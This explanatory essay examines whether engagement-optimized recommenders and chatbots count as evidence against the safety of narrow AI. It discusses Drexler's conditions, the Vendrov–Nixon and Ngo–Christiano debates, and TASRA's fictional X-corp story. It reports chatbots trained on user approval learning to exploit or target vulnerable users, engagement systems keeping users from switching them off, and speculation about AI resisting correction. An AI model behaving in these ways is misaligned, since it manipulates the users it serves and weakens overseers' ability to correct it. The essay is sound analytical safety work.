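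Version 12, the exception, shows the effect of optimizing too hard. The reward model scored it above its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons on messages from users, but in only 43.7% on internal test conversations. With real users, breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning sign. This helps prevent a faulty reward model from reducing engagement, but does not address engagement that is bad for users.

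The training was myopic because it optimized only the next reply in a conversation. As with feeds, the A/B tests added selection over a longer period, here a week. The team also monitored safety and how well the chatbots followed their characters' descriptions.

### Effects on people who use chatbots

OpenAI and MIT ran a four-week experiment with 981 participants to measure loneliness and dependence among chatbot users. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) sets out the study's preregistered questions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

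*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025) reports that voice chatbots at first seemed better than text chatbots at reducing loneliness and dependence, but that the advantage shrank among heavy users. Personal conversations made people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones did, but tended to make them less dependent on the chatbot. The results for heavy use are harder to interpret, because people chose how much to use the chatbot, and loneliness may have led some to use it more. Every participant had a chatbot, so the study can't show whether they would have been better off without one.

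*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned participants to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking to a companion chatbot or playing word games. It found no significant difference between the groups in loneliness, social health or relationships. The chatbot group reported a stronger desire to connect with other people after one week and after two. This is some evidence that light use doesn't make people withdraw from others, but someone who talks to a companion for hours every night may be affected differently.

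None of these studies compared a chatbot trained for engagement with one trained for something else. Meta's tests and the test of Love Reactions did compare differently trained models, but they measured how people used the chatbots and reacted to them, not whether people were better off. A company could study this by asking users in both arms of such a test about loneliness and regret, and running the test for several months.

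Averages could also miss severe harm to a few people. Williams and colleagues observe that, as of 2024, the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do something very harmful happened on some of the only platforms publicly known to optimize for user feedback. This fits their finding that chatbots trained this way can learn to target a small minority of users. But there were only a few such cases, and companion apps may attract people who are already isolated or in distress, so we can't conclude that the training caused the harm.

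## Whether recommenders count against the safety of narrow systems

Drexler claims that strong optimization for a narrow objective can make a system safer if the objective is bounded in space, time and scope and penalizes resource use and unintended effects on people. Engagement recommenders are an obvious test of this claim because they are the largest deployed case of such optimization.

### Drexler's conditions, one at a time

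Drexler writes about objectives that are bounded in space but doesn't say exactly what such a bound is. A recommender's objective seems to have one, because its score depends only on what users do in the app. But many things outside the app affect what users do in it. For example, someone who has stopped seeing friends has more time to scroll.

Each model also has a limited time horizon, from the immediate reactions that X's formula predicts to roughly five days in Kuaishou's return-visit system. That limit is less reassuring for the product as a whole, because each round of retraining and testing starts with users whom earlier rounds have influenced. Many short-term improvements can together change users greatly in ways that nobody chose.

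A recommender's task is narrow, since it only chooses and orders existing items. But its score rises when a user's habits change in a way that leads to more viewing, so limiting the task's scope doesn't protect against such changes.

Drexler writes elsewhere that the goals of engineering design are bounded in value as well as in space and time, and the limit on value may matter more for recommenders. Once a bridge can safely carry its traffic, making it ten times stronger is worth very little. Total watch time has no such limit, since the fifth hour of viewing counts as much as the first.

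Recommenders come closest to meeting the condition on resources. Computation costs money and a ranking has to arrive within a few hundred milliseconds, so engineers have good reason to remove anything that doesn't improve the results. But a feed also uses people's time, and a watch-time metric goes up when it uses more. Facebook's notification system was an exception, because it subtracted a penalty for each notification.

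Recommenders mostly lack a penalty for unintended effects on people. X's negative weights for mutes and reports penalize some effects, but only those that users notice and blame on a particular post. Satisfaction surveys cover a little more. Drexler's proposed models of human disapproval could in principle cover much more, but none of the ranking formulas companies have published includes a term for lost sleep or habits that users regret.

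Whether recommenders count against Drexler therefore depends on which of his conditions makes strong optimization safe. If the bounds and the cost of computation keep a system from scheming outside its task, recommenders fit his account, because there is no sign that any of them does this. If safety comes from a penalty for effects on people, recommenders mostly lack it, and his argument gives no reason to expect them to be harmless. Recommenders don't refute him in either case, because his argument covers only systems that meet its conditions.

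Recommenders are better evidence against Drexler's remark that these conditions are, fortunately, "natural conditions for AI services". Some of the most widely used AI services have run for years without one of the conditions, and their owners have a commercial reason not to add it. This may not have surprised Drexler much, since he warns that following his model of AI services by no means guarantees good outcomes, even when people apply it with good intentions. But if developers won't adopt the conditions on their own, someone has to require them to.

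### Few actions, wide effects

A recommender can take only a few kinds of action, but its users can do anything that people can do. Unlike a chess move, which changes the position on a board, a recommended video can influence a person, who might then quit a job, join a movement or share the video. Drexler discusses a similar problem with oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. Some writers have suggested that oracles would be safer than systems that act directly, but he replies that an oracle also affects the world through its clients' actions, so the distinction can be unclear.

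Recommenders can have these wide effects without general planning. A recommender doesn't need to represent anything about loneliness or politics to learn from its logs that a certain kind of post gets replies. In the experiment on X, switching on a ranked feed changed several political attitudes within seven weeks, and a model can have such an effect without a political objective.

Wide effects aren't necessarily harmful, however. The printing press also affected almost everything people did. Recommenders show that narrowness is an inadequate safeguard only if their optimization pushes towards harmful effects in particular.

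In *Book Review*, a 2019 Slate Star Codex post on Drexler's report, the blogger Scott Alexander gives a reason to expect this. AI may be naturally better at objective goals, such as maximizing clicks on a site, than at vague ones, such as giving the site's users real value. It would then give more power to people who want clicks than to people who want to improve others' lives. Alexander credits this worry to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and says Drexler doesn't specifically discuss it.

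The asymmetry can exist without making users worse off. Suppose a company picks one item from 1,024 and can predict clicks with a correlation of 0.6, but can predict an item's value to the user with a correlation of only 0.2. If everything follows bell curves, ranking by predicted value gains about 0.65 standard deviations of value, and ranking by predicted clicks gains about 1.95 standard deviations of clicks. If clicks and value have a correlation of 0.5, and the click predictions contain no other information about value, the click ranking also gains about 0.98 standard deviations of value. The user is then better off with the click ranking, because the company predicts clicks much better than it predicts value. The value ranking would be better for the user if the correlation between clicks and value were below one-third.

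A company with only click data can't tell which situation it is in. The correlation may also fall as optimization continues. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, a sceptical response to Christiano, summarizes his argument that easy-to-measure goals have a much larger advantage with machine learning than with people and human institutions, so as AI improves, they will be optimized well past the point where they correlate with what people want.

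### Vendrov and Nixon's case, and Shah's reply

In 2019, Vendrov and Nixon argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that engagement feeds had already caused serious harm. They described the feeds as extremely addictive and listed damaged relationships, reduced cognitive capacity and political radicalization among their side effects. They thought aligning recommenders with users' values was one of the best causes to work on, mainly because the work might also help align much more capable AI.

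Vendrov and Nixon also made a rough estimate of the direct loss. People spent about 2.4 billion hours a day on the large platforms, or 100 million years of use per year. If a better recommender would improve that time by 1%, the world loses the equivalent of a million years of healthy life every year. They called 1% conservative, but said the true loss could easily be a hundred times higher or lower. The estimate compares current feeds with better ones, so it doesn't measure harm in the usual sense. Even if it is correct, every user could still be better off with current feeds than with none.

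Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, checked the four sources linked as evidence that recommenders cause harm. Two were news articles, which he ignored on principle. Another studied what users believed about Facebook's algorithm, and if anything it described people using Facebook to maintain relationships. The last was a paper on phones and cognitive capacity, and Shah asked why its findings should be blamed on recommenders when email could just as easily be responsible. He was not convinced either way about whether recommenders were a major problem. He added that without a clearly identified problem, it is very hard to know whether a given change will help or hurt.

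Vendrov agreed that the evidence was weak and speculative, and said he had come to that view over the previous year. In October 2021, he and Nixon added a note to the essay that conceded this but said their main argument didn't strongly depend on the evidence. Vendrov still thought that some changes, such as optimizing for what users would say after reflection and letting researchers study the systems, would be good whether or not recommenders were causing harm. Shah was unsure even about these changes. A company would have to predict most of the users' reflective judgements, and the predictions might be poor.

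The evidence is better now, but it isn't good enough to say confidently whether recommenders cause serious harm. The experiments on time use didn't isolate the effect of ranking, and those on political attitudes gave different results on Facebook and X. Vendrov and Nixon's list of harms therefore still goes beyond what researchers have shown.

Shah and Vendrov also disagreed about what recommenders do. Vendrov said that those trained by reinforcement learning can definitely carry out complex new sequences of actions towards an objective, and that they regularly encounter new situations. Shah thought it was usually better to model such systems as repeating what had worked before, except possibly in the largest projects, such as AlphaZero. The published details of YouTube's systems fit Shah's description better, because these systems estimate each recommendation's value from what followed it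 under an earlier policy. But a system can do harm just by repeating what worked. If sad videos have kept similar viewers watching, it can show them to someone new without planning anything. The dispute matters more for predictions about future systems, since a system that repeats past successes can't anticipate an obstacle it has never met.

### How easily a recommender can be changed

A feed doesn't resist correction. When engineers change a weight, the system uses the new one, even if the resulting ranking would score worse by the old formula. YouTube, Facebook and X have all changed what their feeds reward. A recommender has no obvious way to block such changes by ordering posts, whereas much writing on AI risk is about systems that would try to block them.

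Users have less control over a recommender than engineers do. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, notes that a system with an engagement objective has an incentive to keep its user from turning it off. A feed that makes an app harder to stop using has a similar effect, even if the model has no concept of being turned off.

Correction also requires someone to notice the problem and be willing to accept the downsides of fixing it. In practice, the company may be a much bigger obstacle than the software, because a remedy such as the preference-shift penalty that Carroll and colleagues tested would reduce its engagement, while competitors that didn't adopt the remedy could keep theirs.

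### The company as the optimizer

Perhaps the optimizer is the company together with its market, and the algorithm is only a tool they use. Managers choose the metric, compare versions of the product and keep the ones that make money. Competitors and investors limit how far managers can put other goals ahead of profit. On this view, recommenders would be evidence mainly about companies that sell attention, and poor evidence about narrow AI in general.

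*TASRA* illustrates the idea with a fictional company called X-corp (unrelated to the platform X). Its automated A/B tests select a strategy that gains users by making existing users create problems for each other that only X-corp's tools can solve. The paper calls this racketeering. Some employees complain, but the company keeps putting off changing a profitable strategy. An outside auditor can't work out what the testing system is doing and finds no fault, so the company continues. Nobody at X-corp designed the harmful strategy, but managers who could have investigated it didn't. The story shows how selection and indifference could combine, but it isn't evidence that any company has done this.

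The responsibility can also be spread across several companies. In the flash crash of 2010, trading algorithms from various firms interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. Platforms competing for users' evening hours might similarly produce, over years, a result that none of them intended.

This view is compatible with much of what Drexler wrote. He thought that people building adaptive agents with open-ended goals, such as making money, was a particularly difficult problem. He also expected that the leading concern about AI-enabled communication would be people using it to deceive at scale for profit and power. A company that maximizes profit has an open-ended goal even if each of its models has a bounded one.

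One way to test the view is to imagine the same company using human editors instead of a recommender. It would still earn more when people stayed longer and would still have to compete. Writers would learn what the editors liked, much as creators learn what a feed promotes. Publishers sold outrage long before ranking models existed.

But the editors couldn't choose posts for each person individually. If 100 million people each see 200 posts in an evening, and an editor takes ten seconds to choose each post, the company would need about 7 million editors working eight-hour shifts. So it would have to make one edition for everybody, or a few dozen for different groups. An editor who picks a lead story from 50 candidates applies less than 6 bits of selection for the whole audience, while a recommender can apply up to about 30 bits for each slot in one person's feed.

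Editors would also bring standards that aren't in the metric. An editor choosing posts for a grieving teenager would understand the harm another video about suicide might do. She could refuse to show it, complain to her manager or talk to a journalist. Not every editor would, but employing people creates at least a small penalty for harming the audience. Drexler's conditions require such a penalty, and an engagement score mostly omits it. A company that replaces editors with a recommender has to add it back deliberately.

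So the algorithm does more than replace editors, because it lets the company pursue a poor metric separately for every user. The company's incentives help explain why it keeps that metric, but better incentives wouldn't solve the whole problem, since even a well-meaning platform can mistake what users do on impulse for what they enjoy.

### Ngo and Christiano on measurable goals

Christiano set out his worry about measurable goals in *What failure looks like* (paulfchristiano, 2019). In the first of his two scenarios, AI systems pursue goals that people can measure instead of what people really want, and people gradually lose the ability to steer society.

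Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, at first read this as a claim that narrow systems without agency could cause a catastrophe, which he doubted. Suppose a police force trains a system to reduce reported crime. To lower the number by hiding crimes, the system would have to deal with surveys, researchers and public objections, which seems to require reasoning about as general as a person's. A system that capable could probably also learn vaguer goals from loose instructions, as people do, so there would be less reason to give it such a crude target.

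Ngo made a partial exception for feeds. He thought companies might compete to make them more addictive, but expected this to become a large public health problem rather than a catastrophe, because people would learn about the danger and use tools such as website blockers. The screen-time experiment gives this some support, but Meta's internal figures on its safety tools suggest that many people won't protect themselves this way.

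Christiano replied that he hadn't meant to say anything about narrowness or agency. The systems he had in mind could understand the world in detail, but the people building them would work by trial and error, choosing systems by their measured results without knowing how they worked. Ngo then removed that part of his essay from one site and said on another that he no longer fully endorsed it.

Ngo thought Facebook's feed steered the future weakly, towards political polarization, but without agency. Christiano compared it to a toaster, which steers the world towards more toast only in a trivial sense. Even if the feed increases polarization, it doesn't choose posts for that effect, so making it better at its task wouldn't necessarily make it better at polarizing people. He thought A/B testing came much closer to steering. If a company tested versions of the feed on more people over longer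 periods, it would push the world towards whatever it selected for. On this account, the long tests and holdout groups that companies use to measure effects beyond next week's clicks deserve more attention than a myopic ranking model.

They still disagreed about how systems behave outside the conditions they were trained in. Ngo distinguished the easily collected feedback that developers use in training from the harder-to-collect evidence they use to judge a system after deployment. He expected the second kind to show that many systems had only learned to score well on the first. Christiano expected a smaller gap between performance on the two, because developers would work hard to train systems that also do well on the later evaluations.

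Recommenders offer some evidence for both positions. They are trained on clicks and later evaluated through long experiments, surveys and outside research. Google's model for predicting the long-term effects of ads is the kind of effort that Christiano described. But as Ngo would have expected, Facebook's researchers noticed problems that its engagement metric didn't capture in the 2018 change, although noticing them didn't in itself correct them.

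### Extrapolating to more capable systems

An argument from recommenders to catastrophe needs several more premises. A future system would need more ways to act than a recommender has, which many chatbots and other AI agents already have. Its developers would also have to keep giving it easily measured goals, even though more general systems may be better at following vague ones. The experiments on chatbots trained with simulated approval suggest that language skills alone don't prevent the harm from easily measured goals, since those models understood ordinary instructions and still learned to exploit their users.

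A further premise is that the system would anticipate and prevent attempts to correct it. Recommenders provide almost no evidence about whether a system would do this, because they have so few ways to interfere. Their compliance is therefore weak evidence that a system with more options would comply, and the commercial obstacles to changing a feed are weak evidence that it would resist correction.

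Finally, people would have to fail to intervene while they still could. In the comments on Paul Christiano's essay, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that situations between success and disaster would be unstable. If people had fairly well-aligned AI, they would use it to improve alignment further and would largely reverse things like click-maximizing manipulation on Facebook. If they had lost the power to do so, they would go on to lose nearly all control over the future. Christiano thought alignment would most likely go well enough to avoid catastrophe, but that if it didn't, people might have only a short time to act. People can still change recommenders and have had years to experiment with them, so the slow and incomplete reforms to date don't show how people would respond to a faster and more obvious danger.

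Vendrov and Nixon guessed that solving the problem for recommenders would solve 1–10% of the problem for general AI, but could imagine the figure being 0.1% or 90%. They also warned that if recommenders became helpful and trustworthy, people might hand over more decisions to AI, even if the methods that had worked for recommenders stopped working on more capable systems.
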